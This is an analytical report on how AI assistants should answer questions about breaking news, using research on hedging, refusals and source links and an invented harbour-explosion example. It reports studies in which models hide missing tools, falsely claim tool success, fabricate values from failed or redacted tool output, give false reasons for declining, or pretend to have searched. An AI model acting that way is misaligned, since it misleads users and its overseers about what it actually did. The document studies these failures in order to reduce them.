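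| Find a second source | Search again and check whether two pages share an origin | Nothing |
| Give the time | State when the source appeared and when the search ran | A visible time on every reply |
| List what is unknown | Name the missing facts | Nothing |
| Have an editor check the story | Reread the sources before answering | An independent check before the reply appears |
| Label corrections | Label them if the user asks again | A way to find wrong answers nobody has asked about again |
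| Reach people who saw the error | Nothing | Notices about past answers |
| Let outsiders see changes | Nothing | A public log of answers about major events |

About the harbour incident, an assistant could write: "A national agency reported at 10:15 that three people were injured, citing the fire brigade. I searched at 10:40 and found no second source and no cause. The number may change." A user who later reads about two deaths will understand why the figures differ.

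An editor is harder to replace. At AP, a reporter who wants to use an anonymous source needs approval from a manager who knows the source's identity. An assistant writes each reply in seconds, without human review. A second model could compare the draft with the retrieved pages and block any claim they don't support. That would catch invented details, but it would have passed the answer about India's merchant sailors, which matched its source. An editor might have known that another source existed.

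A newsroom's record of changes is also incomplete. When AP corrects a live online story, it overwrites the earlier version, so readers can't see the old text. Outsiders supply part of the record. The website News Sniffer, for example, saves successive versions of BBC stories and shows the differences, so readers can still compare the BBC News sentence about the earlier police guidance with other versions of the story. It can do this because everyone gets the same page, whereas two people who ask an assistant about the harbour may get different answers that nobody else sees.

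Full Fact's before-and-after tests are probably the closest chatbot equivalent of News Sniffer. But anyone who asked between the rumour and the fact check was left with the wrong answer, even after the chatbots' answers improved.

### Telling people that an answer has changed

Some assistants can already contact users about news, if the user arranges it in advance. In January 2025, OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT, which run a request at a chosen time and notify the user of the result. Google added similar scheduled actions to Gemini that June. Someone worried about the harbour could ask for an hourly check on the number of injured. These features repeat a request, but neither company introduced them as a way to check old answers for errors.

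The best precedent for that comes from the social media site X, where volunteers can add a *Community Note* to a misleading post. Since 2023, X has alerted people who liked, reposted or replied to a post if a note later appears on it. The alert reaches many of the people who took the false claim seriously, so they don't have to look for a correction. But this is easier for X than it would be for an AI company, because one note fits everyone who saw the post.

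An AI company would have to record which claims an answer made about an unfolding event, check them again later, and decide whether any change was worth a message to the user. The newsroom distinction between updates and corrections would help with that decision. A death toll that rises from two to three is an update, and few people want an alert for every update. A reply that wrongly denied the explosion needs a correction, especially if the user lives nearby.

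The searches would take little computing power, because the company could check each event once and then find the conversations that mention it. But finding them means scanning people's stored chats, which some users would object to, and the company couldn't notify anyone who has deleted theirs. A notice about a shooting or a disease could also appear on a phone that other people can see. The notices should therefore be off by default.

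An automatic correction can also be wrong. If the later search finds a rumour, the assistant might retract a true answer and misinform everyone who had received it. So a company would need stronger evidence to send a correction than to answer a question, perhaps two independent sources or a statement from the authority the first answer cited.

The app could avoid most of these problems with a much simpler feature that shows the time of every reply about recent news and offers to check it again when the user reopens the conversation. A person who comes back at noon would then see that "no reports of an explosion" dates from 10:40. The feature wouldn't help someone who never comes back, and most people who got a clear and confident answer have no reason to return.

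## What experiments show about uncertainty, refusals and trust

A timestamp on a reply, or a note that the assistant couldn't search, is useful only if readers take it into account. Researchers have tested many kinds of warnings and refusals on ordinary users, but rarely with breaking news. Some results seem to contradict each other, often because the experiments measured different things.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

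*Stated trust* is how far people say, when asked, that they believe an answer or the system that gave it. *Reliance* is what they do with the answer, such as submitting it as their own. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws similar distinctions and notes that records of real conversations show what users write next but little about what they believe or decide. Experiments can measure stated trust, reliance and appropriate reliance, but only in artificial situations.

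A warning can make users rely less on an assistant without making them more accurate. In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 of them correctly, and a user accepts 40 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The user is correct on 50 questions, because they accepted 40 right answers and rejected 10 wrong ones. A warning then makes the user accept ten fewer answers. If five of those were right and five wrong, the user is still correct on 50 questions. If all ten were wrong, the user is correct on 60.

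### Saying "I'm not sure"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an early experiment on how assistants phrase uncertainty. In September 2023, 404 Americans each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. They could look things up, and most also saw replies attributed to a fictional AI search engine but lightly edited from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the replies were wrong. One group saw the replies with no hedge added. For a second group, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for a third, half began with an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like".

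| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system again from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, so a company that judged the hedges by that rating would have dropped them. People's beliefs about how trustworthy the system was hardly changed.

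People without the AI did best, but this AI was wrong far more often than current assistants are on well-covered news. If the rates in the table also held for an assistant that was right 95% of the time, people without it would be correct on about 77% of questions and people with it on 86–88%. The benefit of hedging would shrink to two or three percentage points.

The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about which replies were wrong. Hedging seems to have worked by making people more careful. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged replies and 23% of the others. They were also better at rejecting wrong replies that had no hedge, getting 43.6% of those questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw no hedges. The researchers didn't test that difference directly, but it suggests the caution carried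 over to the assistant's unhedged replies.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% when it began "I'm completely sure it's". In the medical experiment, people gave the same answer as the AI for 73% of the replies with a first-person hedge. That figure is much higher than 4% partly because it measures agreement with the AI. People who never saw the AI matched its answer 58.4% of the time, so much of that agreement wasn't reliance. The medical replies also included supporting text and links, which gave people other reasons to accept an answer after reading the hedge.

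A news report may lose little trust by saying that a number is uncertain. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, that tested how people respond when they are told how uncertain a fact is. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words rather than numbers. "Between two and four people have died" might therefore reduce trust less than "there is some uncertainty about the number of deaths". However, the experiments covered subjects such as immigration and global warming, not casualty figures in the first hour of an emergency.

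### Confidence labels and highlighted text

An app can also show uncertainty outside the text of the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot reply about a physics calculation, snake plant care or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some replies were right and some wrong, and most carried a sign of the chatbot's confidence or its sources, such as a "low confidence" label, a figure of 30% or 85%, or a sentence like "not all the sources I checked agree on this information".

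The signs made little difference to how accurate people thought the replies were. They rated high-confidence replies 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones 3.62. They also rated right and wrong answers only 0.15 points apart, even though one of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. Once the researchers revealed whether the reply was right, the type of sign no longer affected trust. Among people who had seen a confidence sign, trust rose by 0.45 points if the reply was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

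This conflicts with the medical experiment less than it seems to. Warren and colleagues asked participants for opinions about one screenshot, so they had no answer to submit and little reason to check anything. Such a test can't measure the main benefit of a hedge that works by prompting people to check other sources.

Percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any sign, even though most of the eight users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed had preferred them to labels. The interviews suggest that percentages are ambiguous. Some users read the figure as the chance that the reply was right, others as the share of it that was accurate, and one took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer. In van der Bles's experiments, the uncertainty was about the fact itself, as it is in "two to four deaths". A phrase like "30% confident" describes the assistant instead,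 and readers have to guess what it means.

Highlighting uncertain passages has had mixed results. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI search to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Colouring the uncertain parts lowered people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, even when a second colour marked the high-confidence parts. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with an AI more often without making them better at finding its errors.

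The two experiments measured different outcomes, and people can trust an answer less but still use it. Marks on single words might make the unmarked words look verified. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* also tested a more structured display that marked uncertainty in the relations between parts of an answer. People who saw it clicked on fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. This could be a serious drawback for news, since the assistant can't mark a report that its search never found.

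### Links to sources

Links seem to make people trust any answer more, including a wrong one. Li and Aral gave some participants answers with references, some of which were invented or broken, and the references increased trust whether or not they were valid. But *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which links made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

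In that experiment, 308 Americans answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its replies came with or without three links and with or without a paragraph of explanation. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Reply | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
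| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Adding links to a bare answer led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, while adding an explanation led them to accept more of both.

The experiment also shows how both findings about links can be true. When a wrong answer had links, people rated its justification at 3.90 out of 7, compared with 2.81 without them, but they agreed with it less often. The links made the answer look better supported but also gave people a way to find out it was wrong. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they might have concluded, like Li and Aral, that links make people too trusting. The links also differed, because Theta's were all real and mostly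 accurate.

Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't click any links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of that difference may be due to existing differences between people who click links and people who don't.

Theta's links led to pages that could expose its errors, but a link to an early story about the harbour would only confirm an outdated figure. Showing when the story was published would help more, but nobody seems to have published an experiment on date stamps or cutoff notices in chatbot replies. The closest is a small study of general disclaimers, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), which found no significant effect from moving the disclaimer or making it bold. Its 52 participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer,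 so their ratings are weak evidence.

### What people report about trust and blame

In surveys, users seem wary of chatbots' replies. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. On average, they rated chatbots' replies 3.4 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.1 for trustworthiness, and 81% had noticed at least one inaccurate reply in the previous 30 days. Only 39 of the 1,000 said they never checked replies, and 14 said they always did. The survey may overstate how much people check, since most participants in the Theta experiment ignored every link. But the Theta researchers had asked participants not to run their own searches, the checking method survey respondents used most.

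Warren and colleagues asked about chatbots in general, while a British survey asked about AI and news. The BBC published the survey in October 2025 alongside the EBU study of assistants. Just over a third of adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. People who saw errors in AI news summaries blamed news providers as well as AI developers. The BBC has an interest in publicising that result, but it is plausible, because a reply that misreports a story often names the newspaper and not the search system that picked the wrong page. If an assistant wrongly tells someone that the local paper has reported no explosion, that person may trust the paper less, even though the paper didn't make the error.

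### When the assistant declines to answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested refusals that come from a lack of information, so their experiment is the most relevant to non-answers about news. In February 2026, 599 Americans each read 18 general-knowledge questions with prepared AI replies. Each person saw zero, two or four refusals. Half of the other replies were true and half were false. A refusal read "I'm unable to answer that question", and for some groups it continued with either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information".

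People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as clearly less accurate than the true ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that this could affect how companies train their models. If a company rewards the replies that people rate highly, a model may learn to guess when it should decline.

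Giving a reason for a refusal clearly helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 replies, satisfaction with a refusal rose from 1.23 out of 5 without a reason to 1.91 with one. With four refusals, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. It made no difference which of the two reasons the assistant gave.

Nahar and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the number of refusals, but repetition could also explain it. People who saw two refusals read each reason once, while people who saw four read each reason twice. A stock sentence may lose its effect the second time, even if a new and specific reason would still work. Which explanation is right matters for an assistant without search, which might repeat the same sentence about its cutoff ten times in a conversation about the day's news.

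People rated the accuracy of an assistant's answers about the same whether it had refused none, two or four other questions, although refusals could suggest that it answers only when fairly sure. Their overall opinion of the assistant didn't differ reliably either, except that people with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the one that never refused by 0.41 points out of 5. These people were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

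The result is hard to compare with the carry-over effect in the medical experiment because Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate accuracy, while the medical participants had to answer questions and could look things up. Someone might start checking an assistant more carefully without changing their opinion of it.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied refusals for safety reasons, in which the assistant could answer but won't. They asked 480 Americans to imagine having a harmless or harmful motive, such as collecting old jokes for a book or looking for jokes to offend people. Each participant rated eight replies, made up of four full answers and one reply of each type below. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those for a full answer, on a seven-point scale.

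| Type of reply | Satisfaction | Perceived transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal: "I can't answer that" | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Giving a reason removed more than half of the loss in perceived transparency but less than a quarter of the loss in satisfaction. People seem to accept that an assistant has been open with them but still resent getting no answer. The reason also helped here even though half of the replies withheld something, a much higher share than in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. Each person saw only one reason, written for that request, so this fits the idea that explanations lose their effect because they are repeated.

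People liked *partial compliance* best among the replies that held something back. In this experiment, it meant a deliberately vague reply that seemed cooperative and gave no sign that anything was missing. Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a way to keep users safe without annoying them.

This would be a bad idea for news. An assistant barred from discussing the harbour explosion could write a pleasant paragraph about port safety instead, which is close to what Noels and colleagues call soft censorship. People rated these vague replies as slightly more transparent than an open refusal with a reason, probably because they didn't notice the omission, as someone who had already heard the explosion would. Transparency ratings are therefore a poor test of an assistant's honesty.

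Neither experiment on refusals included a partial answer, in which the assistant gives the information it has and says what is missing, as newsrooms do in the first hour of a breaking story.

### Does an explanation reduce suspicion of censorship?

No experiment seems to have tested whether explaining the knowledge cutoff makes people less likely to suspect censorship during a breaking event. The nearest evidence comes from the medical experiment, in which the 186 people who had seen hedges explained why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. Of these, 102 thought it couldn't answer the question, for example because it had found nothing or found conflicting information. A few suspected it was avoiding liability, protecting its credibility or following restrictions on medical advice.

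So when people have no reason to be suspicious, most of them take an expression of doubt at face value. The wording affected which innocent explanation they chose. Of those who had seen first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limits, compared with 7.4% of those who had seen impersonal ones. This slightly favours "I have no record of an explosion" over "It is unclear whether there was an explosion", since an assistant without search is in doubt because of its own limits.

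It is hard to apply this to the shooting in Butler because the medical participants didn't know the answers, while many people who asked Meta AI about the shooting had already seen it on television. They were more like Warren and colleagues' participants after the reveal, when the confidence signs no longer affected trust and a wrong answer greatly reduced it. A false denial would probably reduce trust in a similar way for a user who knows the shooting happened. It is harder to predict how that user would react to "my information stops in June", because that reply may be true.

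The experiments on refusals also left out the subjects most likely to cause suspicion. Nahar and colleagues excluded politics and religion. Zheng and colleagues asked about transparency, but their refusals were about safety, and people can find a reason clear without believing it. Li and Aral used political questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. They found that Republicans trusted AI search more than Democrats did, and that links increased Democrats' trust more than Republicans'. People on different sides of a story might therefore react differently to the same cutoff notice.

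A direct test would be fairly simple. Within hours of a real event, researchers could show people who already know about it one of three refusals: one with no explanation, one that gives old training data as the reason, or one that also mentions a search setting they can switch on. Researchers could then ask participants why they think the assistant didn't answer, before mentioning censorship. If an explanation cut the share of people who suspected suppression from 10% to 5%, the test would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The groups in the medical experiment had 92 to 114 people.

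The researchers would also need to include assistants that really were suppressing the event, because a good explanation would lower suspicion only of assistants that lack the news. An explanation that lowers suspicion of every assistant makes people easier to fool, just as a paragraph of explanation made people accept more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Meta AI's remark about outdated information might have done well in a test that measured only whether suspicion fell.

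## One question answered over three days

The town of Eastrey, its newspaper, the explosion and all the replies below are invented. At 8:00 on a Tuesday in December 2026, a fuel tank explodes on a dock in Eastrey harbour. Over the next three days, a resident asks an AI assistant four times, "What was the explosion at Eastrey harbour?" The assistant's reliable knowledge ends in June 2026.

| Time | What has happened | What the assistant can find |
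|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8:20 | Fire crews are arriving, and nobody has published anything | Nothing, because search is off |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The *Eastrey Gazette* has a short story about "Sand Quay", the dock's local name | Tide tables and last year's harbour festival |
| Tuesday, 14:00 | A national agency has reported three injured, and a regional broadcaster two dead | Both stories, and a blog that blames sabotage |
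| Friday, 8:00 | The broadcaster has withdrawn its report, and nobody died | The withdrawal, the fire brigade's final count, and old copies of the first report |

### Twenty minutes: no search

A poor reply:

> There has been no explosion at Eastrey harbour. If you have seen claims about one, they probably come from social media rumours.

A better reply:

> I don't know whether there was an explosion this morning, because I can't search the web in this chat and my information ends in June 2026. The fire brigade or local radio will probably have news first. If you can see smoke or fire, move away and call the emergency services. If you turn on web search, I can look.

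The poor reply makes a claim about the harbour based only on a gap in the model's memory. It also explains the question away, even though the user may have felt their windows shake. Perplexity did the same when asked about the capture of Maduro, and CJR criticised its reply for implying that the user had been misled.

The better reply gives the cutoff date and the search setting as reasons for the gap. The resident learns from the date that rewording the question won't help, and they can change the search setting. The reply also names places that might have the answer now. If the resident had mentioned being on the quay, the safety advice should have come first.

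An assistant shouldn't hide that its search tool is missing, but models sometimes do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such deception.

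The structure of the better reply has some experimental support. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, such as when a browser timed out. They checked 3,600 replies by hand for false claims of success, such as "I verified the page". The table shows the results for three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | False claims of success | Useful replies |
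|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: STATUS, EVIDENCE, LIMITATION, NEXT ACTION | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The better reply includes all four fields without labeling them. "I don't know" is the status, the missing search explains the lack of evidence, the June date is a limitation, and turning on search is a next action. But the four-field version changed the wording, rules and layout all at once, so the labels may account for some of the improvement. A tool also failed in every task, so the test can't show whether the format makes models too cautious when their tools work.

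The problem gets worse when users demand a yes or no. In the first three models tested, false claims of success reached 85.0% under the basic instructions when the user made this demand, and were near zero for neutral requests. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the demand may not explain the whole gap.

Now suppose that nothing exploded. A crane dropped a container, someone posted that the harbour was on fire, and the resident asks the same question at 8:20. Every sentence in the better reply is still true. The poor reply is now correct, but only by luck, since the assistant had the same information in both cases. The denial would have been more useful to this resident, which is one disadvantage of suspending judgement.

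The better reply also leaves out any advice to keep the news quiet until someone confirms it. That advice would be sensible for a rumour, but after a real explosion the neighbours may need the warning.

A voice assistant can't show links or a settings menu. It could answer, "I don't know. I can't search right now, and my information stops in June. Try local radio, or call emergency services if you're in danger." That takes about ten seconds to say and still includes the reasons, the date and somewhere to look. If the speaker has a phone app, the links can go there. This advice is based on reasoning rather than test results, because Zhu and colleagues tested only written replies.

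### Two hours: a search finds nothing

The resident turns on search and asks again at 10:00. A poor reply:

> There are no reports of an explosion at Eastrey harbour. Everything there appears to be normal.

A better reply:

> I searched at 10:00 for "Eastrey harbour explosion" and "Eastrey fire brigade" and found nothing from this morning. That doesn't rule out an explosion, because local news can take a while to appear in search results. The *Eastrey Gazette*'s website or the fire brigade's page may have more recent information. If you know the name of the dock, I can search for that.

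The first sentence of the poor reply is false, because the *Gazette* has already published its story. The only source for the second is a page of tide tables. The better reply describes only the search, and it includes the queries, so the resident can see that neither contains "Sand Quay". If they supply the name, the next search may find the story.

This reply deliberately states the time of the search instead of the June cutoff, because once the assistant has searched, the cutoff would be the wrong reason to give for what it doesn't know.

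Models seem to handle this situation less honestly than an outright failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts from fictional company systems, such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. None of the model's replies were dishonest when the tool reported an error. The dishonest share was 8.1% when the tool reported success but returned no data, 18.6% when it returned outdated or expired data, and 45.3% when it returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

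Most of the dishonest replies gave a value that the tool hadn't supplied. A few declined for a false reason, such as claiming to be unable to access account balances when the tool existed for that purpose. This happened in only one of 688 replies under the main instructions and 12 of 688 under more neutral ones. With breaking news, though, even a rare case could do damage. If an assistant's search found nothing and it replied that it wasn't allowed to discuss explosions, the reply would look to the resident like an admission that information was being suppressed.

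When Sethi and colleagues changed the instructions to require the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, the share of dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 replies, 92 changed from dishonest to honest and one changed the other way. When the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of its reply was honest more than 99% of the time, so a company's software could look for that line and show the user a standard notice.

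The main test used one model, and looking up a company record is simpler than searching the news. Two states are probably too few for Eastrey, because the 10:00 search worked and returned pages, but none of them was about this morning. A third state, such as "NOTHING RELEVANT", would describe this better, but Sethi and colleagues didn't test one.

### Six hours: the sources disagree

A poor reply at 14:00:

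> An explosion at Eastrey harbour has killed two people and injured three. Sabotage is suspected.

A better reply:

> There was an explosion at Eastrey harbour at about 8:00 this morning. A national news agency reported at 11:30 that three people were injured, citing the fire brigade. A regional broadcaster reported two deaths at 13:10, citing a hospital worker. I searched at 14:00 and found no second source for the deaths and no official cause. The fire brigade plans to give an update at 15:00.

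Neither source reported two dead and three injured. The poor reply combined the two figures, although the two people who died might be among the three injured. "Sabotage is suspected" also hides that only a blogger suspects it. The better reply leaves the blog out because the resident didn't ask about sabotage. If they do, the assistant can answer that one blog makes the claim but names no source.

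The assistant can now state without a hedge that the explosion happened, since the agency and the broadcaster both report it, citing local officials or staff. Only the deaths and the cause are still in doubt. A general warning such as "details are still emerging" would also cast doubt on the explosion, which everyone agrees happened.

Naming the sources works better than the simpler rule of reporting whatever is newest, because the resident can weigh one hospital worker against the fire brigade. Here the simpler rule would give two deaths, which turns out to be wrong. The sentence about what the broadcaster reported also stays true after the broadcaster withdraws the report.

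This reply rests more on newsroom practice and argument than on experiments with AI. Zhu and colleagues' tasks included no conflicting evidence or partly working tools. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested tools that returned incomplete data and found that models rarely questioned it. The models repeated the faulty call in only 55 of 609 runs. DeepSeek, which fabricated least overall, still fabricated in 27.2% of the runs with partial data. If the search had returned only the broadcaster's story, an assistant might have reported two deaths without any sign of a dispute.

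The better reply might need three searches to check for a second source, one each for the event, the deaths and the cause. They would cost three cents at the price OpenAI and Anthropic charge developers, and would probably add a few seconds. The assistant could send the undisputed facts and any safety advice first, then add the disputed figures when the later searches finish.

Checking can also be selective. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) found that the model Qwen3-32B made an unsupported final claim in 33 of 512 replies, although its instructions forbade guessing and a single tool call would have settled the question. In a separate test of 64 cases, an automatic rule added 21 tool calls, only about one for every three cases. It corrected all ten wrong claims and left unchanged the 11 that had been right by accident. The benefit depends on the model. Gemma 4 called the tool in all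 512 of its first replies, so the rule would have had nothing to fix.

### Three days: an early report withdrawn

On Wednesday the broadcaster withdrew its report, because the hospital worker had been talking about a road accident. Old copies of the story remain on other websites. A poor reply on Friday:

> The explosion killed two people and injured five, although details may still change.

A better reply:

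> Nobody died. The fire brigade's final count, published on Thursday, is five injured. On Tuesday I told you that a regional broadcaster had reported two deaths. It withdrew that report on Wednesday because the deaths were from a road accident. Investigators haven't announced the cause of the explosion.

The poor reply combines a withdrawn figure with a current one, and its caveat doesn't show which part is wrong. The better reply states the settled injury count without hedging and limits the uncertainty to the cause. Hedging the count too could make the resident distrust a correct number, since in the medical experiment with hedged replies, people seemed to become more careful about the unhedged ones as well.

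The better reply also connects the new answer to the old one, because the resident may remember only "two deaths" from Tuesday. The assistant attributed that figure to the broadcaster, so it has no mistake of its own to correct. If it had sent the poor reply on Tuesday, it should now begin with "I was wrong on Tuesday when I told you that two people had died." One such sentence is enough, since Anthropic's instructions for Fable 5.1 ask Claude to own its mistakes and work to fix them without excessive apology.

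An assistant can do this only if it has access to the earlier conversation. Claude's users can turn past-chat search on or off. In a new chat without that feature, the assistant could still mention that an early report of two deaths was wrong, because anyone asking about the explosion may have seen that report.

### What the text should carry and what the interface should show

An assistant that says "I searched at 10:00" can be wrong about its own actions, just as it can be wrong about anything else. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined 13 models working with simulated calendars, weather services and other tools. The models reported a tool's result without having used any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

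The problem was partly caused by the software around the models. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model used no tool, the model had written a request for the tool and a final answer together. The software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool. Most of these models are now old, and the rates depend heavily on the setup. One Qwen model called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls. But readers can't reliably spot the problem from the text. In a sample of 100 replies, at least two of the three human annotators accepted eight replies that described plausible results from tools that had never run.

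*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", which OpenAI found in real ChatGPT conversations. A model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, this happened in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns, or about one in 2,800. A log has to show the query as well as the tool, because a label that read only "Used the browser" would have been accurate and made the false impression more convincing.

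The product should therefore generate the log from its own record of what ran, rather than have the model write it. An entry for the second Eastrey question might read "10:00, 'Eastrey harbour explosion', 10 pages, newest from Monday." OpenAI already gives developers such a record, so much of the remaining work is to show it to ordinary users in a readable form.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes a stricter version. Whenever a tool runs, the software creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and digital fingerprints of the query and the output. It signs this with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't forge a receipt. The software then compares the reply with the receipts and gives the user a label, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded". In a test with 1,200 faulty replies and 600 clean ones, the software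 caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. The check took less than 15 milliseconds. However, Basu had inserted the errors into otherwise correct replies, and errors that occur naturally may be harder to catch.

Basu's rule for claims of absence would need changing for news. Under the rule, "nothing found" passes only if the search returned zero results. The Eastrey search returned tide tables, so the honest statement that it found nothing about an explosion would fail. If a search did return zero pages, a "Fully Verified" label beside "no reports of an explosion" could persuade the resident that nothing had happened.

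A log also can't show what a search missed. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that automatic checks can catch inventions that leave a trace in the tool's output, but largely miss those built on truncated data. And a signature doesn't protect users from the company that holds the key. A company that wanted to suppress news of the explosion could run a real search on a filtered index and log it accurately. But the resident could copy the logged query into another search engine and compare the results, which they couldn't do if the assistant said only "I found nothing".

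The table divides the work between the text and the interface and gives the support for each choice.

| Information | Where it belongs | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Search was unavailable or failed | Text, with a status line for the software | Experiments by Zhu and colleagues and Sethi and colleagues |
| Queries and search times | A log in the interface, with the time also in the text | Basu tested error detection but not the effect on readers |
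| Who reports what, and when | Text, with links beside each claim | Newsroom practice; one experiment found that links helped people reject wrong answers |
| What is unsettled | Text, attached to the uncertain fact | Experiments on hedging, but not on breaking news |
| End of the model's knowledge | Interface, and in the text when search is off | Argument |
| Where to look next | Text, with a button to turn on search | Argument, and part of the four-field format |
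| No suggestion that the user was fooled | Text | Argument from the Maduro replies |

The interface can also help with caveats that people stop reading. If the resident asks ten questions with search off, they will soon stop noticing the same sentence about June 2026, as Nahar and colleagues' experiment on refusals hints. The app could keep a line on the screen reading "Web search is off. Information ends June 2026", with a switch beside it. The first reply would explain the problem in full, and later ones could just say "I can't check that without search either". People may learn to ignore the line too, but it doesn't lengthen every answer.

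A log also makes it easier to keep replies short. Anthropic's instructions for Fable 5.1 tell Claude to state the answer in one or two sentences after its last tool call, but the six-hour reply about Eastrey takes five sentences. A two-sentence version could read: "An explosion at about 8:00 injured three people, according to the fire brigade. One broadcaster has reported two deaths, but I found no second source." The search times and queries can go in the log, but the doubt about the deaths has to stay in the reply because residents who never open the log still need it.
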